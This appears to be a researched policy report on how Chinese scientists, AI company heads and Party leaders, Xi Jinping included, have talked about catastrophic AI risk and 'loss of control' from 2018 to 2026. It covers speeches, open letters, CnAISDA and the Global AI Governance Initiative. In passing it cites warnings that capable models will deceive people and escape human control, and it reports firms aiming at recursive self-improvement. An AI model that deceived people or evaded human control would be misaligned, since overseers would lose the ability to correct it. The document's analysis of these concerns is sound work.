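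In June 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported another warning from Yao: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He called for attention to "existential risks". The Shanghai dialogue's statement a month later, of which Yao was the most senior Chinese signatory, matched this warning. He spoke about AI's dangers again in December 2025 at a scientists' forum in Tengchong, in south-west China. *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI* (Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports that he also acknowledged the technology's potential for good.

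Xue Lan co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* with Yao and others that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". His own remarks are milder and mostly about institutions. On the Sanders panel he complained that international agreements on AI "are fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He came closer to a warning about control at the Hong Kong forum, where he moderated the panel with Gao. Faisal reports that he said developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it.

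### The open letters and other scientists

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Zeng signed, as did BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, who co-wrote the 2021 paper. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Zeng also signed this statement, as did other Chinese academics and industry leaders.

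Huang has long had mixed feelings about superintelligence. In 2015 he hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that he couldn't tell whether people would meet "angels or devils". By mid-2025 he was arguing that the right response to risk was to speed up defences rather than slow AI down. He said that one should build a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp. Logogram points out that Huang's institute, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research.

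Zhou Bowen has done more through his own institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. Elmgren credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, but finds Zhou's wider plan for safe AGI short on detail.

These scientists sometimes use similar words to mean different things. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said at an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", by which he meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, and worried more about fraud with faked video. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI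 security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

Elmgren thinks it unlikely that such warnings are a performance for foreigners. Most of those he collected are in Chinese, many from events with entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. He thinks it more plausible that some scientists, especially those who took up the subject recently and say little of substance, want to look like members of a global class of farsighted experts. That explanation fits Huang and Yao poorly, since both were discussing the subject before ChatGPT made it fashionable.

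### What company heads say

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI more than they used to, but mainly as something to build. It is now hard to argue that China's laboratories are not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything). Several experts long insisted that neither the laboratories nor the government was, as Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Tsinghua centre on international security, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public, emphasising long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

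Xiao gives no quotations and was making a case for talks with Washington, which would be easier if the two countries' developers agreed. The summary does not attribute a fear of catastrophe or loss of control to either man. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* records an older and plainer example from 2023, when Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, cautioned against losing control to advanced AI.

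Other recent remarks treat self-improving AI as an engineering goal. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To the writer, Chinese companies seem to be becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match human ability but do not think much about artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed it. If so, they could pursue self-improvement in good conscience, because the catastrophe in the 2021 paper depends on a system far beyond human ability.

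Zhipu's ambition is in tension with the 2024 Beijing red lines, which its chief executive signed. It does not clearly violate the red line on self-improvement, however, because Zhipu's staff could approve each step.

Company leaders have also said publicly that they worry about losing to the United States, and people who think they are behind have less reason to delay voluntarily. In January 2026, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said that China had only a slim chance of catching up and lacked the resources to do so, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026).

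### The sceptics

Some Chinese experts consider AGI remote or irrelevant. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, has explained that the government's "AI Plus" plan prioritizes spreading AI through the economy over AGI. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* gives the plan's targets as 70 percent adoption of AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of development. He objected to letting a few company chiefs set it. He suggested civil aviation as a model, because airlines and manufacturers innovate under strict safety rules. Similarly strict rules would demand a great deal of AI developers.

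Another group sees catastrophic risk as an American preoccupation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), written by someone who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries' experts, reports that the Americans wanted to discuss models that deceive people or act on their own. Chinese policymakers and industry figures were mainly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and the filing of models with regulators. Some of the Chinese experts asked why a country without a basic federal law on AI should lead the conversation about safety.

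The most hostile reading is that talk of danger is a pretext for holding China back. In September 2026, Chinese experts told the state newspaper *Global Times* that Americans for and against a slowdown both aimed to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The newspaper is nationalistic and picks its experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of wider opinion. People can also believe in the danger while thinking that Americans exploit it. Two days earlier, the newspaper ran *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which one expert says that no "winner" of the race could escape AI's risks.

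In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found more doubt about a slowdown than outright rejection of it outside state media. Many sceptics questioned American motives or thought a slowdown unworkable. Some influential members of China's AI policy community privately described growing concern about the most advanced systems and an interest in slowing down. Private remarks are harder to explain as propaganda, though the speakers knew they were talking to American researchers.

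### How common the worry is

These statements, like the signatures from the dialogues, cannot show what share of Chinese AI researchers fears a catastrophe, and the same few names recur. Measuring that share would require a survey that asks randomly selected researchers directly about extinction or loss of control, rather than about *anquan* in general.

Counts of research papers are a rough guide to how concerned Chinese scientists are about catastrophic AI risk, because a researcher can study how users trick a chatbot into breaking its rules without believing that AI might end civilisation. In May 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month relevant to the safety of frontier AI, and identified 11 key research groups. The count covered work on alignment, on making models robust against attack, and on testing for dangers such as power-seeking and help with chemical or biological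 weapons. It showed that the field was active but small compared with China's enormous output of AI research, though the count is now more than two years old.

Sheehan noted in 2024 that most of the Chinese work came from leading universities and relatively little from the big AI companies, whereas American companies published much more. The worry was therefore more visible among academics than among the people building the largest models. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) finds that philosophers, social scientists and natural scientists frame the problem of superintelligence differently.

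Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that worries about AI replacing workers have "shot up" over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. This suggests that politicians hear more about unemployment than about other AI fears, though it does not prove that few people fear extinction.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

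The worried scientists' clearest institutional success is CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, trace it to a small group that wanted a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. When Max Tegmark raised the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. That September, Zeng mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" on a slide at the United Nations.

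The association launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, promoted the association in a newspaper article and said it had government support. In the article, she also defended China's open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness helps people find problems.

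CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The members do not all give extreme risk the same weight. Concordia AI reported that in November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

The association mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. It has no power to regulate companies. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had dedicated staff, research teams or its own budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the association's members test models, but they were already doing so before it existed.

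At the launch, the founders presented a document whose English version asks scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds, so it is less specific about when anyone would have to act. The association's English name also puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety abroad and development at home.

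Singer and colleagues expected the July 2025 World AI Conference to show how much influence CnAISDA had. The association gained a prominent platform at home but did not visibly gain authority. It hosted the conference's first plenary devoted to AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The conference also released a governance plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI found it unclear how anyone would implement them.

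The association's leading figures have since been more visible than the association itself. In 2026 Zeng and Xue spoke on the Sanders panel. Xue and Zhou Bowen took part in a Shanghai forum that covered recursive self-improvement, according to *AI Safety in China* by Concordia AI, which organised the event. Three universities hosted the December forum in Hong Kong. This fits Singer and colleagues' prediction that the association would matter mostly through the standing it gave to existing experts and institutions.

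### Whether the scientists influence leaders

Gao briefed the Politburo on AI in October 2018, more than two years before he and his colleagues published their paper on AGI. The briefing shows that he had access to the leaders, but not that he told them about runaway AI. An account in which scientists warned the leaders, the leaders grew concerned, and China founded a safety institute therefore lacks clear support for its first step.

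Better evidence comes from the 2021 call to keep AI "always under human control", which the science ministry's expert committee issued while Xue chaired it. Almost the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023, and again in his speech of July 2026. Since Party officials choose such wording carefully, the committee's text is a plausible source. The drafters may instead have taken a common idea from the international debate, or liked it for the Party's own reasons.

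Singer and colleagues note that a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's Paris launch, produced unusually concrete language about risk. They think the scientists behind the association may have contributed. But Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who gave the lecture at that session, is not one of the four people they profile as builders of the association. DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025 had also put AI at the top of officials' agendas. Singer and colleagues believe the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

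That motive would explain why the association received a platform abroad but apparently no staff or budget at home. The scientists would still have mattered, because officials who wanted China represented among the world's AI safety institutes needed credible people, and those were the scientists who had worried about AI risk for years. The scientists may have let the state use their reputations in order to get an institution.

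In March 2026 Zhou Bowen began chairing a new working group on AI safety standards, which is a more practical sign of influence. The group is apparently under TC260, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, a police research institute and two state cybersecurity bodies. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. Standards can become tests that companies must pass, so as chair he can affect what developers do more directly than he could by giving a speech in Paris.

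The state can also influence scientists. Elmgren notes that Chinese experts have considerable freedom until the leadership settles its view, and that shrewd ones avoid contradicting that view afterwards. Party officials and policy advisers have long repeated that "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Gao's "Development is paramount" resembles that slogan, and may reflect his own judgement, the leadership's or both.

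## What the Party leadership has said, from Politburo sessions to Xi's 2026 speech

The Party's leaders have spoken about the risks of AI since at least October 2018, when Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo. At first they gave the subject a sentence or two in long texts about technology and growth. By July 2026, Xi was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" in a public speech in Shanghai. Most of the statements in between were addressed to officials and scientists inside China. Leaders also gave several speeches to foreign audiences, in somewhat different language.

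### First mentions, 2018 to 2023

The October 2018 study session was the Politburo's first on AI. Xinhua's summary, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is mostly about gaining a lead in the technology. Xi said AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning roughly that it would pull other industries along, and he wanted its core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Risk comes near the end, in a paragraph about improving people's lives. After asking for more AI in health care, elder care and public security, Xi called for "analysis and prevention of potential risks" so that AI would be "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wanted research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, but he named no specific danger.

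The Politburo returned to the subject in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. At a quarterly meeting on the economy, it concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and also "take risk prevention into account", as Jiang and Feng report in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. This was the first Politburo statement to mention AGI. The Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so the leaders may not have meant machines as capable as people. They did not specify the risks. Earlier that month, the CAC had drafted rules requiring developers to submit generative AI services for a security assessment before release, to keep out content about subversion, violence or pornography. The leaders were probably more familiar with those risks than with runaway AI.

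On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting on national security at which leaders again discussed AI. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction the same day. The Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) covered the two events together, but the official account of the meeting gives little evidence that Party leaders and Western scientists were worried about the same thing. Participants discussed how to "safeguard political security" and improve the "security governance" of internet data and AI. Their call to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" was about China's national security as a whole. According to the *Beijing Youth Daily*, they also wanted to assess "potential risks" and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, which is almost the same wording Xi used in 2018.

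### AI among the public hazards, 2024 and 2025

The Third Plenum's call in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety carried more weight than any of these remarks, because it was part of a formal Party decision. China Media Project (2024) concluded from the decision that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda". Xi and other members of the Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials on the decision, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI. Xi would therefore at least have had a chance to approve the official explanation of the AI clause.

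The plenum grouped AI with threats to public safety, and the leaders continued to do so. On 28 February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that the session placed AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, industrial accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Xi wanted officials to prevent harm in all these fields. Three days earlier the government had released a revised national emergency plan, which lists AI safety with animal epidemics and financial anomalies among the risks officials must monitor.

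The February session and the emergency plan support Sheehan's inference from the plenum that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. They are weaker evidence that the leaders feared AI might escape control, because an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would also belong on the same list.

### The April 2025 study session

Xi devoted a second study session to AI, officially on its "development and supervision", on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's sudden success. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical standards, and wanted systems for "technology monitoring,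 early warning for risks, and emergency response".

These remarks fill one paragraph out of six. The English version of Xi's remarks has about 580 words, divided roughly as follows:

| Subject of the paragraph | Words |
|---|---|
| AI's importance and China's progress so far | 120 |
| Basic research, chips, software and self-reliance | 90 |
| Data, industrial applications and computing power | 105 |
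| Policy support, education and talent | 115 |
| Risks, regulation and emergency response | 75 |
| International cooperation | 70 |

Risk takes up about an eighth of the text. Xi spent more words on chips and software, and even more on industrial applications. His first practical advice was on how to "win superiority in the field of AI", and the headline is about self-reliance, applications and "orderly development".

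The summary uses the word *kekong* (controllable) twice, with different meanings, as the Chinese text in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* shows. That text comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the paragraph on chips, Xi asks for hardware and software that are 自主可控, meaning that China can develop and run them without depending on foreigners. In the paragraph on risk, he repeats the 2018 formula, "safe, reliable and controllable". Simply counting the word would therefore overstate how much Xi said about safety.

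Specialists drew different conclusions in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's reference to unprecedented risks his "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that documents at this level usually contain a sentence or two on safety. They added that Xi described no particular technology or disaster, and that government texts had already mentioned similar monitoring and emergency systems. In their view, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

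Helen Toner of Georgetown was more struck by how little had changed. The summary contains nothing about large language models, AI agents or AGI, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the systems then making the news. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the passage on chips was a direct answer to American technology controls, and suggested that the leaders probably saw falling behind on AI as an "existential threat". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China was trying to win by using AI across its economy rather than by racing to AGI.

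Singer was right that the wording was stronger, and Toner was right that the summary gave no new account of what might go wrong. Singer's expectation of quick regulation had less support. Wagner and Zhou observed that the standards bodies already had detailed work plans, so it was unclear whether a sentence from Xi would speed them up.

### Xi's domestic speeches in 2026

Xi used the word *shikong* (loss of control) at a Politburo study session on "future industries" on 30 January 2026, but the public did not learn of it for four months. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave the lecture. Xinhua's summary, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, mentions risk only in a call to "guard against related risks".

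The full speech appeared in *Qiushi* on 1 June, according to Li Lecheng's *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (2026). In the Chinese text, Xi asks officials to prepare for "new types of risk" and gives three examples: technology going out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethical norms, and misuse of data. He again calls for technology monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. This passage is in the last of his five points, after those on planning, research, companies and government support.

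Xi's speech *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026) was only partly about AI. In an English translation, the main fields are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G mobile networks. Technology going out of control could therefore mean an accident with an engineered microbe just as easily as a robot that fails to follow instructions.

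Xi next spoke about the dangers of AI on 8 July 2026, to about 4,300 people in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. The event combined the national science awards with meetings of the two national academies and the China Association for Science and Technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). Hubei Daily (2026) printed the complete speech. The last of its six points deals entirely with ethics and safety. In it, Xi said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. He wanted ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, better assessment and monitoring of risks, emergency response, and more Chinese influence over international rules for technology.

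Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a briefing from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, described the change in tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The language does differ from the "potential risks" of 2018. But the image of a double-edged sword also implies that AI is useful, and earlier in the same speech Xi put AI first among the frontier fields in which China should organise major research projects.

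Some of the apparent change in the leaders' words in 2026 could come from fuller publication, because official summaries can leave out remarks about risk. Xinhua's summary of the January speech left out loss of control, and the official summary of the July speech, which *Hubei Daily* printed on the same page as the speech, left out the reference to a double-edged sword. Outsiders have relied on summaries of the 2018 and 2025 AI sessions, so Xi may have said more about risk in those sessions than is publicly known.

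### Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang abroad

China's leaders began warning foreign audiences about AI well before Xi's Shanghai speech. Premier Li Qiang stressed AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang went further there on 21 January 2025. According to Concordia AI, he described unchecked international competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a common Chinese term for a highly probable but neglected danger. He promised that China would not "engage in reckless international competition" and compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence on a motorway.

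Concordia AI sees this as a sign of greater concern, because senior officials seldom call anything a gray rhino and have tended to act after using the term about financial risks. But Ding used it for competition between countries, not for an AI system that humans cannot stop. The United States was also restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, which gave China an obvious interest in warning against rivalry. With his comparison to brakes, Ding was arguing for going faster safely, which suits his role as head of the Party's commission on science and technology.

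Three months after Ding's speech in Davos, Xi told the Politburo how China could "win superiority" in AI. Xi said much more about winning than Ding had, but the two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can try to win a competition while wanting rules for it.

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He said the risks of AI had attracted wide attention and that society needed more agreement on how to balance development with security. His main proposal was a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which became WAICO. Li's remarks on risk were milder than Ding's, and he spoke at greater length about sharing the technology and countries that might be left without it.

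### Xi at the World AI Conference, 17 July 2026

Xi had never spoken at the conference in person before. The foreign affairs office of Yunnan province posted the Chinese and English versions of his speech side by side, as Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). The English is the official translation, which Xinhua also released as Xi's *Full text* (2026). It differs from the Chinese in several of the passages on risk:

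| Chinese | Closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能引发的各类内生和衍生风险 | the various endogenous and derivative risks that AI gives rise to | "inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger" |
| 推动构建……体系 | promote the building of systems | "put in place" systems |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | "always under human control" |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | give equal weight to development and security | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
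| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly we must improve measures to prevent loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

Xi discusses risk mainly in the second of his four "observations". He says that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, then asks countries to take seriously its *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生) risks. *Neisheng* risks, such as a flaw in a model, arise within AI itself, while *yansheng* risks, such as effects on society, follow from it. The Chinese sentence has no equivalent of "may", so Xi was speaking of risks that AI does create.

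Xi proposed the same remedies he had given the Politburo in April 2025: laws and regulations, technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said they should prevent abuse and malicious use and keep AI under human control. The phrase he used, *renlei kongzhi* (人类控制, "human control"), is less ambiguous than *kekong* alone. It cannot mean freedom from foreign suppliers, and it is hard to read as censorship.

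In the next sentence, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short English report for foreign readers, kept this complaint and the phrase about human control in its account of the second observation, but left out the two kinds of risk and the early-warning systems. The Associated Press report, Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026), began with global cooperation and the objection to overstretching. Many foreign readers would therefore have learned about Xi's diplomatic message but little about his warning.

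"Loss of control" appears near the end, after a classical saying about adapting to changing times. In the Chinese text, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control. The official translation includes both the fast progress and the measures but loses most of the connection between them. This connection is the closest Xi came to the argument of scientists who want safeguards to keep pace with capability. He did not say who might lose control, how, or what the measures are. In the same sentence, he called for regulation of precisely the right strength, which officials could use to argue against rules they consider too strict.

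Xi's firm promises in the speech were that, over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes, build centres for AI applications with six international groupings, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. He made no comparable promise about testing models, delaying their release or reporting accidents.

### How specialists read the Shanghai speech

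Three specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference explained the new language differently. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes that the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and that the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. She adds that the word *neisheng* may reflect concern about safety flaws in the design of models. However, she considers it unproven that China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers use the term.

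Her main reason for doubt is an essay that *Qiushi* published the day before the speech. She reads it as suggesting that the Party is moving towards a broad idea of human control, which includes protecting people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Under that idea, citizens who let chatbots think for them could be a concern even if every chatbot followed its instructions. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, also heard participants discuss other kinds of control, including whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers so that the authorities could monitor them.

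Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads the speech as guidance on policy. She expects tighter regulation, beginning with more capability testing before release and stricter rules on which models companies may publish. She also notes that Xi endorsed open source again, even though releasing stronger open models carries greater risks. She thinks Beijing does not want to waste the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models, which could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Tighter regulation and continued support for open source partly conflict, because companies cannot recall open-weight models. If Schaefer is right about both, officials will have to decide which open models are too dangerous to publish.

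Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, links the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, she argues, decision makers thought that the dangers of the most advanced models were distant and that rules on applications were enough. As Chinese models approach the frontier, in her view, leaders who want international credibility have to show that they share international concerns. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether anything will follow from it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, an example of how close Chinese models had come to the frontier.

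Lu also notes that Xi made safety the second of his four points in Shanghai, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly with other matters. In a domestic speech on 8 July, which Lu counts as part of the same shift, safety was the last of six points, although it had a point to itself. The difference may be due to the occasion, since the 8 July event celebrated Chinese science and the Shanghai event was about governing AI.

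Arcesati and Lu could both be right, because leaders may become more worried about powerful models while also seeing diplomatic value in saying so. The January speech is the best evidence against a purely diplomatic explanation. In a closed Politburo meeting, Xi spoke of technology going out of control, and the first public summary left those words out, so it seems unlikely that he wanted only to impress foreigners. However, editors may have revised the speech before *Qiushi* printed it, and Xi was talking about several technologies besides AI.

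### What changed and what stayed the same

Between 2018 and 2026 the leaders' language about risk became stronger and more detailed. Xi spoke of "potential" risks in 2018, "unprecedented" ones in 2025, and a danger that was "increasingly apparent" in July 2026. From 2025 he combined the general aim of controllable AI with calls to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. By July 2026 he was using the words "loss of control" in public. The change may look larger than it was because the 2026 texts are fuller, but that cannot explain all of it, since "unprecedented" appeared in an ordinary summary in 2025 and the Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight was in a formal decision.

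The Party changes its wording carefully, so these additions matter more than how often leaders repeated "safe, reliable and controllable". Officials and scientists who want money for research on runaway AI can now quote Xi's words in support, which was much harder in 2018.

The leaders' priorities changed much less. Every domestic text puts growth and technological strength first and presents safety as a condition for development, not as a reason to stop it. In Shanghai, Xi used the image of a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. None of these statements describes how AI might cause a catastrophe, mentions human extinction or names a capability that would be too dangerous to build, though the scientists who signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 had done all three.

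### At home and abroad

The leaders' policy on AI risk is the same for foreigners and the Chinese public. Xi recommended emergency systems to the Politburo in 2025 and recommended the same systems to the world in his 2026 Shanghai speech. He spoke of loss of control both times. State media published the Shanghai speech in Chinese, and Arcesati points out that Xi was addressing the nation as well as the world.

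Xi's emphasis changes with his audience. In January 2026 he told the Politburo that China should seize the "high ground" in science and industry. In Shanghai he said AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks such lines are aimed at developing countries, which fear exclusion from the AI economy, rather than at policymakers in Washington. For those countries, a promise that AI will stay under human control also promotes Chinese technology.

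The wording on control also differs, though less. In domestic texts, the leaders generally ask for AI that is "controllable". The clearer phrase, "always under human control", comes from two texts with an international audience, the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the Shanghai speech. The official English translation of the Shanghai speech shifts the emphasis further toward safety. Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and security, but the English says only that it "lays great emphasis on safety and security".

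## The Global AI Governance Initiative and China's diplomacy at the United Nations

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for governing AI internationally, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. The forum's participants are mostly developing countries that take part in China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. China's Permanent Mission to the UN then sent the text to the Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter's heading lists agenda items from sustainable development to the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Initiative does not mention biological weapons.

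The English text, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opens with a warning about "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". Eleven proposals follow:

| No. | Proposal | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put people first; use AI for sustainable development, climate and biodiversity | General aims |
| 2 | Obey the laws of countries that receive AI products; do not use AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other states | Sovereignty |
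| 3 | Develop AI "for good"; stop misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime; be prudent with military AI | General aims; extreme risk |
| 4 | Give all countries equal rights to develop AI; share it under open-source terms; oppose exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | Equal rights; technology restrictions |
| 5 | Test and manage AI according to its level of risk; developers should make it predictable and keep it under human control | Extreme risk |
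| 6 | Protect privacy and personal data | Ordinary harms |
| 7 | Avoid bias and discrimination | Ordinary harms |
| 8 | Set up ethical rules, reviews and accountability | Ordinary harms |
| 9 | Proceed gradually and by consensus, respecting differences between countries' policies | Procedure |
| 10 | Develop technology for governing AI, including AI that prevents AI risks | Extreme risk, indirectly |
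| 11 | Give developing countries more say and more help; discuss an international institution within the UN framework | Equal rights |

The initiative's proposals come to about 700 words in English. The sentence on terrorists and criminals and the phrase about human control account for about 35 of them, or 5 percent. A broader count that includes the rest of the proposal on testing, the sentence on military AI and the proposal on governance technology comes to about 145 words, or a fifth. Sovereignty, equal rights and technology restrictions take up about 235 words, or a third. No proposal mentions mass death or human extinction, though Zeng Yi had told the Security Council three months earlier that AI could cause extinction.

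The Global AI Governance Initiative clearly calls for human control of AI, but it addresses that instruction to "R&D entities", the organisations that build AI. It does not propose that anyone check whether they comply. It also calls for tests based on risk levels, without specifying who would run them or what would happen to a model that failed.

Some of the proposals also conflict with each other. Open-sourcing powerful models makes them available to terrorists too. Fully respecting differences between national policies would make it hard to set up the international audits that scientists called for in Beijing in 2024. The objection to "unilateral coercive measures" obviously refers to American limits on chip sales to China.

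The Initiative was also meant for domestic use. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reports that Gao Lin, a CAC official, suggested at a TC260 event in early November 2023 that standards writers treat the Initiative as a guiding framework. A Chinese engineer could therefore cite its line on human control when proposing a standard, even though that line does not bind foreign governments.

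### Zhang Jun's speech and the Bletchley Declaration

China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had used more vivid language in July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he wanted to keep AI "from running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), another English version of the speech, has a "runaway wild horse" and a "stop button". Unlike a pause, a stop may be permanent, but the difference is probably due to translation, and both versions refer to people's power to interrupt a machine.

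Zhang asked leading technology companies to avoid "developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". This went further than the Initiative, which contains no proposal that companies refrain from building something. He also called for "risk warning and response mechanisms" to prevent risks beyond human control. Xi recommended much the same systems to the Politburo in April 2025, almost two years after they appeared in China's diplomacy.

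The rest of the speech was closer to the Initiative. Zhang warned about terrorists misusing AI, asked for equal access for developing countries and condemned the pursuit of "technological hegemony" through exclusive clubs. In the unofficial copy, he blames "a certain developed country" for this, evidently the United States, while the UN record has the plural. Zhang also said China would "continue to prioritize development". He suggested that the Security Council study the use of AI in conflicts, but offered no Chinese rule or test that would enable anyone to press the button he had described.

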